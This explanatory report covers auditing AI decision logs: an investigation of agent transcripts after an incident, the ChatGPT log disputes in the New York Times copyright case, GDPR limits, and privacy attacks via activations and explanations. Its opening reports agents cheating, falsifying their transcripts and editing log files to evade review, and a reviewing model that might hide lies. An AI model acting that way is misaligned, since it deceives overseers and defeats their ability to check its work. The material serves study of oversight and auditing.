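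They also could not fill the gaps by running the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

### Who reads a log of this size

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. It went through all the transcripts twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as trying to deceive people or delete messages. It wrote an explanation for each passage it picked out and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then studied the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

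The review used about $400,000 of computing (roughly $300 per transcript), which OpenAI provided free. If the transcripts averaged 10 million tokens, storing all of them would take less than €1 of disk space. Review was therefore by far the largest cost in the formula for the value of a log, and most companies could not have afforded it.

The model's reading was often unreliable. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The results also depended on how the investigators phrased the question. By a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents had shown an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates using a looser definition were about 50%.

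Some agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They cheated anyway, but the belief led them to look for ways to falsify the record. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made the record show a false action or result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they can't rule out subtler cases. Some agents also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism.

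Wijk and colleagues changed their conclusions as they received more records. At first, they had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later about 285. By tracing messages, they found that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI put the share at about 30%. Only on their third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts, did they discover the falsified records and learn that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. An auditor who sees only the records that a company selects could make similar mistakes and never find out.

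OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates, agreed on seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, apart from the cases they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Commenters on the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that the scope was far too narrow and that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the first records proved insufficient.

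The commenters also criticised the choice of reader. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the analysis. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. A model from another developer could check a sample of its work, which would reduce this risk but add to the cost of review.

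## How privacy and secrecy limit logs and explanations

A chatbot's logs can settle a dispute, but they also contain the letters, medical questions and money worries of people who have no part in it. The law firm Anderson Kill thinks a copyright case against OpenAI may become the first significant test of when a company must hand over such logs. Even if a company deletes its logs, an explanation can still reveal who was in a model's training data or how the model works.

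### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they unlawfully used its articles to build AI products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen similar cases have been before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan since April 2025. One issue is how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles. The evidence is in OpenAI's output logs, which pair users' prompts with the model's replies.

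OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable form for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026) (the Times and the other news organisations in the case). In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its logs. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that mentioned their work. If so, the court could preserve those conversations only by stopping OpenAI from deleting almost everyone's logs.

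On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a legal right to erase. Wang thought it was too early to weigh the burden against the need for the evidence. A court can permit deletion later but can't restore a deleted log, which favours preserving first. But a user who deleted a chat about an illness could no longer count on OpenAI to erase it.

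The duty to save new logs lasted four and a half months, ending on 26 September under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. Maatman and colleagues report that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set apart and preserve data from certain accounts linked to listed web domains. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom because of privacy law.

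### How many conversations the plaintiffs needed

Meanwhile, the two sides had been negotiating over a sample of older logs. In a brief to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) says the news organisations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, while reserving the right to ask for more. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and, according to Anderson Kill, leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and the logs of business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. It therefore contains none of the deleted conversations the May order was meant to save.

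The plaintiffs and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related specifically to their work. The table shows how many such conversations each sample would contain at those rates, and how much the count would typically vary by chance.

| Conversations disclosed | Relevant ones expected | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 to 60 | 32% to 13% |
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | 7% to 3% |
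| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | 3% to 1% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | 0.8% to 0.3% |

Twenty million conversations are probably enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' articles overall. Expanding the sample to 120 million would expose another 100 million conversations to reduce an already small error. The larger sample would matter more to a small publisher whose articles appear in only a few of the 20 million.

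### Whether to hand over the whole sample

In October 2025 the plaintiffs demanded the entire sample. OpenAI offered to search it using search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words, and hand over only the relevant conversations. For the others it would provide the results of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type of use without showing anyone the text. The plaintiffs told the court that OpenAI had gone back on an agreement to hand over everything. OpenAI denied there was such an agreement.

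Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November and refused to reconsider in December. She reasoned that even conversations without copied text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence depends on how people use ChatGPT. US law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and a court deciding whether OpenAI's copying qualifies may consider how much of ChatGPT's use is unrelated to news articles.

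OpenAI objected that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers does not make a conversation harmless. Its process was not designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone directly, such as a diagnosis or a trading strategy. Combined, such details can also identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

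The brief also objected to unequal treatment. The Times had so far avoided handing over its own staff's logs from an AI tool, partly by claiming reporters' privilege, while ChatGPT's users were not parties to the case and had no chance to make a claim of their own. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI separately warned that the order would let anyone who sued an AI company demand tens of millions of conversations without first narrowing the request.

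Judge Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, describes three safeguards that he and Wang considered sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order what the parties may do with the evidence. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 appeal decision against disclosing thousands of wiretapped conversations. Stein considered that case different because the government had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given OpenAI their messages. He also found no case that required a court to choose the least burdensome method.

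Stein's ruling has limits as a precedent, because a district judge reviewing such an order asks only whether it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another judge could balance them differently and still be upheld. The argument from consent is also weak for third parties, since a user may describe a friend's illness without asking the friend.

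OpenAI's alternative would have exposed far fewer people. The plaintiffs estimated that it would disclose at most about 1,200 conversations. But the blog points out that the party that runs the search also controls the tools and the definition of a match. The other party can't check whether the search missed anything or try a different theory.

### Too many redactions, and a second set of logs

The sample OpenAI delivered on 15 December contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang put the number of logs at about 15.4 million, so each had over 1,200 redactions on average. At a hearing in January she called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the redactions less heavily, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. OpenAI delivered a new version on 22 January, about a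 week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say many redactions remain, including some of their own names and web domains, which makes it harder to search for their articles.

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, leaving her reasons for a later opinion. The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The total matches two collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, that the plaintiffs say OpenAI had already assembled and stripped of identifying details for its own tests. The plaintiffs date the larger collection to June 2023 or earlier. Their claim matters to the privacy argument because OpenAI had described removing such details from even 20 million logs as slow and expensive.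 The company estimated that the work would take about 12 weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025).

In July the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that it continued to delete logs after the May 2025 order, including more than a million that they had selected for the sample, and replaced those with others. It replaced another 731,402 logs because of what it called a processing error. They also accuse it of falsely claiming that it could not search its logs. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs show substantial copying.

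*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies breaking the order or misrepresenting its ability to search. In *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026), the company calls the sanctions request an attempt by the plaintiffs to avoid proving their case. In September the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix.

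Replacing deleted logs with other logs restores the sample's size but can leave it biased. Suppose users delete 10% of all conversations but 30% of those in which ChatGPT copied an article. The rate of copying among the remaining conversations is then 0.7/0.9, or 78%, of the true rate, and sampling more of them does not correct this. Letting users delete conversations to protect their privacy can therefore bias every later audit, even if the company acts in good faith.

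### European limits on keeping logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts logs in two ways. Data minimisation means a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means it may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. A lender that keeps logs to answer complaints can justify storing the income its model received, but would find it harder to justify storing the applicant's full bank statements if the model used only one figure from them.

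A legal duty to keep logs is compatible with the GDPR, which allows a company to process personal data when EU or national law requires it to. People can't demand erasure of data that such a law requires the company to keep, so a bank could refuse to erase a log entry during the AI Act's minimum retention period. After that, it needs another reason to keep the entry, such as a lawsuit it can reasonably expect, and the possibility that someone might ask about the entry one day is too vague.

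An order from an American court does not count as a legal obligation under EU law. An American judge could therefore forbid a company with European customers to delete data that a European regulator requires it to delete. The October 2025 agreement avoided this conflict by excluding European users' requests, so OpenAI no longer had to preserve their conversations as evidence.

A log can still contain personal data after a company replaces the names in it with codes. Under the GDPR, data remain personal if someone could connect them to a person by means reasonably likely to be used. For example, a log with customer numbers instead of names is still personal data for the bank that holds the list of customers.

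### Turning activations back into text

Storing a model's activations and deleting the text may not avoid these rules, because the activations look like meaningless lists of numbers but may still identify the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, different texts almost always produce different activations in a transformer. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two texts with the same activations.

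They then recovered the text from the activations. This is feasible because most language models read from left to right, so the activations at the first token depend only on that token, those at the second token on the first two, and so on. Someone who has the model can proceed in three steps:

1. Run the model on each token in its vocabulary until one produces the stored activations for the first position.
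2. Keep that token and try each possible second token after it.
3. Repeat to the end of the text.

Guessing a 500-token text one token at a time from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 500 × 100,000 = 50 million attempts, whereas guessing the whole text at once would be hopeless. At 2,000 tokens a second and $2 an hour for the GPU, 50 million attempts take about seven hours and cost about $14. Nikolaou and colleagues developed a better way to choose the guesses, which needs far fewer of them.

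A company that stores activations and still has the model should therefore protect them as carefully as the text. A thief who stole only the activations would find the text harder to recover. Rounding the numbers heavily or adding noise also makes recovery harder, but a researcher tracing a circuit needs the original numbers. Storing only named features would take up less space and reveal less of the wording. But if the record includes an applicant's name, it still links her to features such as "bankruptcy" and "pregnancy" that were active while the model assessed her.

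### Finding out who was in the training data

Explanations can leak private information even if the company deletes every log. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) examines membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a man's record was in the data would reveal his diagnosis.

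Their attack works on gradient explanations, which list how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The attacker submits the person's details and measures how widely the numbers in the explanation vary. If the variance is below a threshold, he concludes that the record was in the training data. He can choose the threshold by training a similar model and comparing its explanations for records he did and didn't train it on.

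The attack depends on a model being more certain about cases it has already seen, which is common when the model fits coincidences in its training data. Suppose a model adds up a score z and converts it into a probability p with the log-odds formula used for the additive models above. The explanation for input i is then

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

The first factor, p(1 − p), shrinks as the model becomes certain. It is 0.21 at a probability of 70% and 0.0099 at 99%. If the score changes by 2, −1 and 0.5 for a unit change in three inputs, the two explanations are:

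| Model's probability | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.420 | −0.210 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.005 |

The inputs matter in the same proportions, but the variance in the second row is about 450 times smaller. A lender that hides the probability but publishes the gradients therefore reveals much of what it meant to hide. If the lender divided each explanation by its largest number, the rows would be identical, removing this clue, but the applicant would still learn which input mattered most.

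Shokri and colleagues found that gradient explanations could leak a significant amount about individual records. Explanations made by changing the inputs and observing the output were more resistant to attack. Some explanations disclose records without any attack. For example, a lender discloses three training records if it tells an applicant that she resembles three past borrowers who defaulted and shows her their details.

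How much an attack's average success rate matters depends on how rare members of the training data are. Suppose the lender trained its model on 10,000 of a city's million adults, and an attacker correctly flags 70% of them but wrongly flags 40% of everyone else. He would flag 7,000 members and 396,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the people he flagged would be members. But some people can be at much higher risk than the average suggests. Those with unusual records are often easier to detect, because a flexible model has to fit them almost one by one.

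### Copying a model from its explanations

Explanations can also expose the model itself. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) compares copying a model from its predictions alone with copying it from predictions and gradients. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. A rival could therefore copy a linear credit model with 23 variables from one prediction and its gradient, instead of the 24 well-chosen predictions it would need without gradients.

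They also gave a method for a small neural network with one layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and is off when the sum is negative. The gradient of the output is the sum of the contributions from the units that are on, so it changes only when a unit switches on or off. The copier moves along a line through the space of possible inputs and looks for places where the gradient jumps. If the gradient changes from (0.3, −0.2) to (0.5, −0.6), the difference, (0.2, −0.4), gives the weights of the unit that switched, apart from their sign. A further calculation determines the signs.

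For a network with h hidden units, the number of gradient queries grows roughly as h log h and does not depend on the number of inputs. A network with 100 hidden units and 1,000 inputs has about 100,000 weights. Each prediction provides one number, so a copier without gradients would generally need around 100,000 queries. With gradients, the copier could locate each of the 100 switches to within a millionth of the line by halving the interval 20 times, using about 2,000 queries. In experiments, Milli and colleagues also trained copies to match both predictions and gradients, which took orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that used predictions alone.

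Later work extended the problem to counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed the result. *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) showed that these explanations can help an attacker copy a model accurately with few queries, because each one identifies a point on the border between approval and refusal. The bank in the earlier example approves people whose income is at least three times their debts. It might tell one applicant that she would have been approved with debts of $13,667 on her income of $41,000, and another that he would have been approved with debts of $20,000 on his income of $60,000. Someone who saw both explanations could work out the whole rule.

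This is also the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested a customer might receive. The risk in ordinary lending is modest, because a rival can't easily submit 2,000 loan applications, and a letter with four brief reasons reveals much less than a gradient. An online tool that lets anyone vary their income and see the effect is easier to exploit. Limiting the number of queries per person would slow down anyone trying to copy the model, but it would also hinder an auditor testing it.

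### Trade secrets and withheld reasoning text

A lender may call its model a trade secret for an honest commercial reason or to avoid scrutiny, and an applicant can't tell which. The European court requires a judge or regulator to decide what to disclose. This protects the secret from rivals, but the applicant has to rely on an official who may have little time or technical help.

Developers of language models also withhold reasoning text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the original text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals can train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Their model can learn much more from 1,000 tokens of reasoning than from a one-word answer, because the reasoning shows each step towards the answer.

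The developer can still monitor the original text, so outsiders bear most of the loss. Suppose a model refuses a loan after counting the applicant's debt twice, and the summary mentions only "a high level of debt". A loan officer who reads the summary would probably accept the refusal. Summaries also prevent independent researchers from checking a company's claims about monitorability. As a compromise, the developer could give the user a hash of the full text with each summary. If the decision led to a lawsuit, a court could check the stored text against the hash, and competitors would not see the full text in the meantime.

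### What each protection costs an auditor

Keeping logs only briefly gives the strongest protection against theft and lawsuits, because deleted logs can't be stolen or handed over in court. It also prevents researchers from studying older records. If OpenAI had deleted every conversation after 30 days, nobody could have drawn a sample covering two years of ChatGPT's replies.

Random sampling preserves the history while exposing only a small fraction of users. It works poorly for rare events, as the table of sample sizes shows, and it can't help an applicant unless the sample includes her.

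A company that de-identifies logs has to choose between the risk of removing useful details and the risk of leaving private ones in. OpenAI's first version of the sample removed so much that Wang called it unusable, and a lighter version leaves in more of the private details that OpenAI warned about. Which details to remove depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor looking for copied articles needs publishers' names but not users' cities, while one looking for regional bias needs the cities.

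Aggregate analysis hides the conversations and releases only counts. OpenAI cites its own research on a million ChatGPT messages, which programs classified without any researcher reading them. This works well for common kinds of use, because an auditor can check the classifier on a few hundred examples that volunteers agree to share. Results for rare events are much harder to verify. If 0.006% of conversations contain copied articles and the search misses half of them, an auditor who read 1,000 of the rejected conversations would expect to find 0.03 mistakes. She would have to read 100,000 to find about three. She could instead add test conversations with known copying and see whether the search finds them, but this tests only the forms of copying she thought of.

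Counts can also expose a person. If a report lists 41 refusals in a town one day and 42 the next, a neighbour who knows who applied in between learns the result. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. For a simple count, the noise is typically k/ε, where k is the most entries one person can contribute. If each person contributes one conversation, a count of 200 copied articles would typically be off by 10, which an auditor could accept. If a person can contribute 50, the noise rises to 500, more than twice the count itself.

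Every further question also weakens the guarantee. The values of ε add up, so 100 questions at 0.1 each give a total of 10. At that total, the formula allows one person's data to change a probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. An auditor therefore has to choose a few questions in advance and can't follow up every surprising answer. She also can't use a noisy count to explain why the bank refused one woman. Developers can also apply differential privacy while training a model, which limits what its explanations reveal about anyone in the data. This usually lowers accuracy, and it doesn't stop a rival from copying the weights.

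Giving full access only to a trusted auditor loses the least information, but it can go wrong if the auditor depends on the company's equipment and cooperation. In the copyright case, OpenAI set up laptops in a single room in San Francisco so that the plaintiffs could inspect its training data. The News Plaintiffs say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI's engineers later erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results on one machine.

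Baker and colleagues propose a way for governments to check each other's AI programmes without exposing their models to theft. An auditor could run agreed tests on the declared model, data and code in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides can physically secure, and take away only the results. An auditor checking a lender might resubmit 10,000 past applications with only the applicants' race changed and report how many decisions differed.

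They also warn that verification could itself expose sensitive information and concentrate power. To limit these risks, they would monitor only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, thoroughly vet any monitoring device, and require several parties to approve enforcement. Many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. The size limit would also exclude almost every bank's credit model. A smaller version, in which a regulator's staff work on a secured machine at the lender's office, needs no new technology. The applicant would still have to trust the regulator's result, unless its staff could also tell her why she was refused.

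## How much explanation people can use

Even when a lender can disclose its model and logs without compromising privacy or secrecy, someone still has to read them and act sensibly on what they find. Developers often assume that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same predictions with different amounts of explanation.

### Whether seeing a model helps people catch its mistakes

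In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. The simplest model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. It priced a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $840,000.

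The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group saw this formula and another saw a longer one that used eight features. Two more groups had the same models but saw only the predictions, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

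People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. On average the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions, so they would have done better to follow it. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of $50,000 or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

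The last two apartments each had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the model priced both far too high. It priced the one with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The paper's statistical tables imply that their estimates were on average about $37,000 closer to the model's price, or 2.5% of that price. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, the gap was about $7,000, or 4.5%. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. For the apartment with two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference between the two groups in how far their estimates were from the model's price.

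In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less. The message improved people's estimates, and among those who got it, the researchers found no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't.

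Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to information overload, meaning that the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Of the four groups with a model, the one that saw the eight-feature formula had the most to read and made the worst estimates for ordinary apartments, which fits this account. But the researchers didn't measure attention directly, and the message would also have helped someone who noticed the three bathrooms but wrongly trusted the formula to allow for them.

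The participants were members of the public who received a fixed payment regardless of how well they did. But a loan officer who has used one scorecard for years might know where it fails.

### Explanations written by language models

An explanation in ordinary words is easier to read than a formula, but it can persuade people even when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult yes/no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

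| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike, while sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

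Whether explanations or sources are more useful depends on how often the model is right. When the model's answer was right, people were correct 4.8 percentage points more often with an explanation alone than with sources alone. When it was wrong, they were correct 14.6 points less often. If people behaved the same way with a better model, explanations would lead to more correct answers than sources once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would be correct in 75% of cases with explanations and 71% with sources, but they would accept 83% of the model's mistakes with explanations and 68% with sources. A lender that employs loan officers to catch the model's mistakes might therefore prefer sources, even if its officers made slightly fewer correct decisions overall.

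Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. For example, the answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the difference may be partly due to those three questions.

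In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a similar test that included reasoning text. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. About 25 people in each of five groups judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
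|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without reasoning text, so the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The group shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, and the researchers conclude that only these arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But with about 100 wrong answers per group, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence that reasoning text helped people recognise right answers is somewhat stronger.

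The study gives better reason to doubt people's feeling that they have understood. When participants found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. After reading the one-sided argument, they were also most likely to say they understood how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument after the answer was produced.

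In some studies, trust and performance did not change together. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's explanations made people better at judging its plans but had little effect on their trust in it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants used an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer about research papers. They trusted the language model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. A lender that asks its staff only whether they trust an explanation won't learn whether it helps them find errors.

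### How disclosure can conceal

Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) argue in *Managing Opacity* that publishing more information can make an organisation harder to understand. They distinguish visibility, meaning that outsiders can obtain the information, from transparency, meaning that outsiders can follow how the organisation reached a decision. They suggest that more visibility reduces transparency beyond some point.

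A disclosure can bury important facts among unimportant ones, either by accident or on purpose. For example, if a court orders a lender to disclose why its model refuses so many applicants from one district, the lender could obey by handing over 200,000 pages of records with the relevant test result on page 143,000, where finding it would take a lot of work.

An organisation can also influence readers by choosing what they see first. Stohl and colleagues describe companies that brief selected audiences before they publish the full information. Those audiences then examine the full version less closely because they think they already know what it contains. A short summary at the front of a long disclosure could have the same effect.

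Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much information is too much. One of their examples shows that the amount of information matters less than how hard it is to search. Some American states used to keep public employees' salaries in binders at the statehouse. Putting the same figures in a searchable online database made them far easier to use. A large disclosure hides the most information when it has no index or the reader doesn't know what to look for.

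*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) adds that people can see every part of a system without understanding it. When image-recognition software gave people offensive labels, its engineers had full access to it but could not say exactly where the problem arose. Code and training data also describe a system at only one moment, and many systems keep changing. Ananny and Crawford argue that people learn more by interacting with a system and studying the institution around it. If loan officers confirmed a credit model's refusals within four seconds, for example, the model's code would not show it.

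Disclosure achieves little unless someone has the power to act on it. An applicant who finds a fault in a published model can complain, but only the lender can correct the fault, and only a court or regulator can force the lender to do so.

### Readers other than the public

Information can still be useful when the public doesn't read it. In the apartment experiments, the model's formula seems to have distracted participants, but it helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues choose apartments that would mislead the model, because they could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. They note that finding such cases would have been harder with an opaque model.

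A specialist has time, training and a particular question. A court's task is even narrower, since it usually needs the records of only one decision. If a loan file contains 5,000 tokens, a judge could read it in about 15 minutes, even if the lender holds millions of other files. The lender therefore has to keep an index linking each applicant to her file and let the court search it without help from the lender's staff.

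Public disclosure can also help people who never read it. If a journalist or rival finds a fault in a published scorecard, every applicant benefits from the correction. But at least one capable person must have a reason to look, and technical material can take much longer to study than ordinary text. Each of the sparse circuits, for example, took about a day of a researcher's time to explain.

### What people can read, and what a sample can find

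A person who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in eight hours, or 160,000 tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. The language model in the earlier storage example generated a billion tokens a day, so reading its output would take 6,250 people. At €40 an hour, they would cost €2 million a day, compared with about $280 to generate the text and 7 cents for the disk space to store it.

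People can instead read a random sample. If a fault occurs in a share p of records, the chance that a sample of n records contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/p. The table applies this to 500-token records, and one person can read 320 of them a day.

| How often the fault occurs | Records needed | Days for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 |
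| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 94 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 940 |

The number of records people need to read hardly depends on the size of the log, as with an inspector's checks for falsified records. To find a fault that affects 1 record in 10,000, they would need to read about 30,000 records, which would cost about €30,000. If they find no such fault, the lender can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 record in 10,000. In a log of two million replies, up to 200 could still have the fault.

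This calculation assumes that readers recognise every fault they see. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted about half of the wrong answers they saw. Readers who missed half of the faults would need 60,000 records instead of 30,000.

A lender can reduce the number of records it has to read by sampling where faults are most likely. Suppose 80% of the faults occur in refusals, which make up 20% of the records. A fault that affects 1 record in 10,000 overall then affects 4 in 10,000 refusals, so reading 7,500 refusals gives a 95% chance of finding it. Reading only refusals would miss wrongful approvals, so the lender should also read some approvals.

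### Layered explanations and warnings

Different readers need different amounts of detail, so a lender, for example, could prepare several versions of an explanation. The applicant could receive up to four reasons, the loan officer a page showing how each variable changed the score, and a court the full record.

| Reader | Material | Tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | letter with up to four reasons | 100 | 20 seconds |
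| Loan officer | effect of each variable | 1,000 | 3 minutes |
| Court | full record of the decision | 5,000 | 15 minutes |

If officers spent three minutes on each of a million decisions a year, their time would cost €2 million. The lender could give officers the one-page version only for disputed or unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them, but they didn't test this.

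Each version has to agree with the longer ones. A lender could put harmless reasons in the letter and leave the important one in the full record, where few applicants would look. Linking each reason to the entry that supports it would make this easier to detect. But participants in Kim and colleagues' study seldom opened the sources, so the lender or regulator should also assign someone to check a sample of the links.

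Warnings add very little reading, and the apartment experiment suggests they can work. The warning in that experiment named the unusual feature and appeared only on apartments where the model was badly wrong. A lender would need a program to decide which applications are unusual, and that program would make mistakes. Officers who see many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore them all.

### AI systems that read logs

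A language model can read an entire log. A GPU working at full capacity could process a billion tokens for about $39, according to the formula used earlier for recomputation. Using a model to review each record several times costs much more, as in the $400,000 review of OpenAI's agent transcripts.

An AI reader can miss faults or raise false alarms, and a single score may not show which mistake it makes more often. For example, a monitor that misses 20% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound records gets 0.72 on OpenAI's monitorability score, as does one that misses 10% and wrongly flags 20%. The table uses assumed rates to show how much work different monitors would leave for people if 100 of a million records contained a fault.

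| Faults missed | Sound records flagged | Faults found | False alarms | Days for one person to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
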